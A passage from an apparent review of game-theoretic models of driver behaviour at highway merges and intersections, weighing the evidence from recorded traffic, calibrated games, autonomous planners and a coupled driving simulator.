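| Game, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 | 3% |
| Game, best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 | 9% |
| Game, angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 | 13% |

The paper's headline 25% improvement is thus a reduction in squared error. Most of it came from the adjustable angle, since squared error fell by only 5% when drivers were modelled as egoistic, as in the ordinary Nash model. The baseline had no parameter that could adapt during a merge. A non-interactive forecaster that kept updating each driver's preferred speed might have achieved some of the same gain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of modelling concern for others.

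The estimated angle also changed too quickly to be a personality trait. In one merge, the main-lane driver looked egoistic at two seconds and more prosocial at five, when the car dropped back to open a gap. After the other car merged, the driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again. The angle seems to summarise whether a car is currently making room, which can still help prediction.

In the ramp example, the angle is indistinguishable from an ordinary cost weight. Suppose the main-lane driver has an angle of 45° and the merging driver is egoistic. With the merging car's plan held fixed, the main-lane driver cannot change the merging car's cost, so the angle only multiplies the main-lane driver's own cost by $\cos 45°$, or about 0.71. At the variational equilibrium, the main-lane car drops back 4.43 metres instead of 4, exactly as it would if its driver were egoistic with a cost of $0.71a^2$.

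Schwarting and colleagues found merging drivers significantly more competitive than the other drivers. But a driver whose lane is about to end has to push in, so the difference may reflect the situation more than the driver's personality.

In a later master's thesis, *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning For Autonomous Vehicles*, Seferlis (2023) built a receding-horizon game that updates its estimates of these angles from recent observations by approximate Bayesian inference. In simulated merges and intersections, the average prediction error approached zero. However, the simulated drivers had true angles to estimate, which human drivers may not have. Some tests also started with guesses close to the true angles. In one, the first guesses were 20° and 60°, and the true angles were 0° and 80°.

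### A calibrated game against other models

The most informative comparison on recorded traffic is in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which used recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C. Its game has ten adjustable parameters per vehicle, including a preferred speed, weights on comfort and on conflicts, and a delay of up to three seconds in seeing what others do.

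After calibration, the game reproduced the paths of 819 vehicles with a mean position error of 1.00 metre. This error measures fit, since the calibration adjusted ten parameters for each vehicle and the model was also given the vehicle's destination. For 96 vehicles not used in the calibration, with only the route known, the mean error was 7.42 metres.

That was still the lowest error among the models they compared. They also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly calibrates on nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest:

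| Alternative model | Additional mean error compared with the game |
|---|---|
| SUMO, a standard rule-based traffic simulator, after calibration | 3.61 m |
| Driver model learned by inverse reinforcement learning | 0.93 m |
| Same model, vehicles plan independently | 0.33 m |
| Same model, vehicles cooperate | 0.32 m |

The two "same model" rows differ only in the coupling between the vehicles, so comparing them isolates the effect of the game. The game reduced the mean error by about a third of a metre, which is statistically significant but small compared with an error of more than 7 metres. The independent version beat SUMO by about 3.3 metres, so most of the advantage over SUMO came from other parts of the model. A few badly mispredicted vehicles can also dominate these mean errors.

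The study does not support open-loop play in particular. Khakpour and colleagues computed approximate feedback equilibria and did not compare them with open-loop or leader-follower versions, or with the large neural models that other researchers train on driving data. They describe the equilibrium as a computational device and do not claim that drivers solve games.

Their results show that a good fit does not guarantee safety. The recordings did not determine the weights on avoiding conflicts and on steering effort. When they simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. They then set the two weights from safety and comfort targets and stiffened the penalty for contact, which reduced the collision rate to zero. Ordinary traffic probably contains too few near-collisions to show how strongly drivers would act to avoid one.

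### Planners among recorded cars

A planner can also take the place of one recorded driver. Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2022) did this with a receding-horizon potential game in *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving*. They doubt that a car can learn another driver's cost function during a short encounter, so their planner starts with a typical one. It then compares the other cars' actual actions with its forecasts and uses the difference to correct the next forecast.

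Liu and colleagues replaced 10 merging drivers with their planner in NGSIM recordings from Interstate 80 near San Francisco. The planner completed all 10 merges, mostly at the same average speed as the human driver. Its smallest distance to another car was larger than the human's in 8 cases. They write that the planner was safer in every case where this distance was below 40 metres, but their results include an exception, in which the smallest distance was 25 metres for the human and 20 metres for the planner.

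The other cars in this test replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the planner. If a driver had slowed to let the human merge, the same gap opened whatever the planner did, and no car made room if the planner merged somewhere else. The trial therefore shows that the planner can find a path through real traffic patterns. It provides little evidence about whether the equilibrium predicts how people respond, because Liu and colleagues reported distances and speeds instead of forecast errors.

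Other planners avoid committing to a single equilibrium concept. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, notes that the right concept depends on whether drivers negotiate simultaneously or commit in turn. An automated car may be unable to determine which applies. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, therefore consider a Nash equilibrium and two Stackelberg equilibria, one with the automated car as leader and one with it as follower. The car's plan starts with a shared section that must suit all the behaviours considered, and then branches. They tested the planner in simulations built on INTERACTION, another set of traffic recordings. This is a sensible way to plan when the concept is uncertain, but it does not establish which concept people follow.

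### Two people at a merge point

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) could choose where the cars started and see how drivers used the pedals, which researchers cannot do with recorded traffic. Nine pairs of people each drove 110 merges together, 990 in total. They looked down on two lanes that joined at a point, and could accelerate or brake but not steer. Neither driver had the right of way. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and every trial would have ended in a collision if both had held their speed.

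The starting positions and speeds largely decided which car went first. In 5 of the 10 conditions with unequal starts, the same car went first in every trial without a collision, and in another condition there was only one exception. In the fitted model, each additional metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a car's odds of going first. Being 0.8 m/s faster with the same projected lead cut those odds by a factor of about 15. The faster car usually approached from further back.

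In a merge, either car going first can be an equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one goes first. The pairs of drivers mostly settled on the same order, often before they had interacted. In most trials, one driver accelerated and the other braked as soon as they gained control. Differences between pairs affected the order only when the starting conditions were nearly balanced, so Siebinga and colleagues urge caution in attributing recorded merges to driving style.

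The pedal inputs fit the theory less well. Drivers held one level of acceleration and then changed abruptly to another, so their speed traces formed triangles. A driver who continuously minimised squared deviations from a preferred speed would produce smooth curves. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers settle for a plan that is good enough and replace it only when it stops working. They advise caution in using game models to predict drivers.

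The triangles are stronger evidence against continuous optimisation than against fixed plans, because a driver who holds the pedal still for a second or two is following something close to an open-loop plan. The triangles also rule out only some cost functions, since a penalty on every change of pedal position could make it optimal to hold an input and then switch. The setting was also artificial, because the view from above makes speeds easier to judge and 110 merges with one partner give people time to learn that partner's habits.

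### Whether re-solving supplies the correction

A fixed plan cannot react, but a receding-horizon controller soon replaces it with a new one. Liu and colleagues argue that this approach resembles human driving, because people look a few seconds ahead, revise their plans when something changes, and consider what others want.

Their own simulations show the limits of this reply, because re-solving corrects the state but not the planner's model of the other driver. Without the correction step, their planner solved a new game every half second from the right positions, but its model still treated the other driver as more cautious than was usually the case. It collided in 264 of 500 encounters on a narrow road. When the correction step revised the model, there were no collisions.

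Signalling is a second omission. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink object that game theory leaves out communication between drivers. In an open-loop equilibrium, every driver already knows the others' action sequences, so a driver who brakes early to show willingness to yield does worse on their own objective without telling anyone anything new. Re-solving the game lets the other car respond to the new position, but it still gives no driver a reason to signal through movement.

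Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, offer an alternative model that does not use an equilibrium. Each simulated driver has a plan and a probabilistic belief about where the other car will be, which it updates as that car moves. If the perceived risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold, the driver makes a new plan. If the risk stays low for long enough, the driver returns towards normal driving. Both drivers do this throughout the merge, so each updates its belief in response to the other's corrections.

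They fitted the thresholds to the 18 drivers in the simulator experiment and simulated all 990 trials. The model produced the triangular speed traces. It had 29 collisions, compared with 28 for the humans, and a mean gap at the merge point of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5. In a few trials, both simulated drivers braked after a misunderstanding and one came to a complete stop, which did not happen with the human drivers.

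These figures measure fit, because the thresholds came from the same trials. They show that a model without equilibrium play can reproduce this behaviour, but not that it predicts better than a re-solved Nash game. The recordings are public, so researchers could test this directly by fitting both models to some of the pairs' trials and predicting the rest.

### Carmakers' part in the research

Carmakers have supported work on both sides of this question. Ford funded the potential-game planner, and two Ford engineers are co-authors. The Toyota Research Institute helped fund the work on social value orientation, and Nissan helped fund the merging experiment. The tests used simulations, recorded traffic and a driving simulator, so they do not show that any driverless car in public service uses an equilibrium solver.
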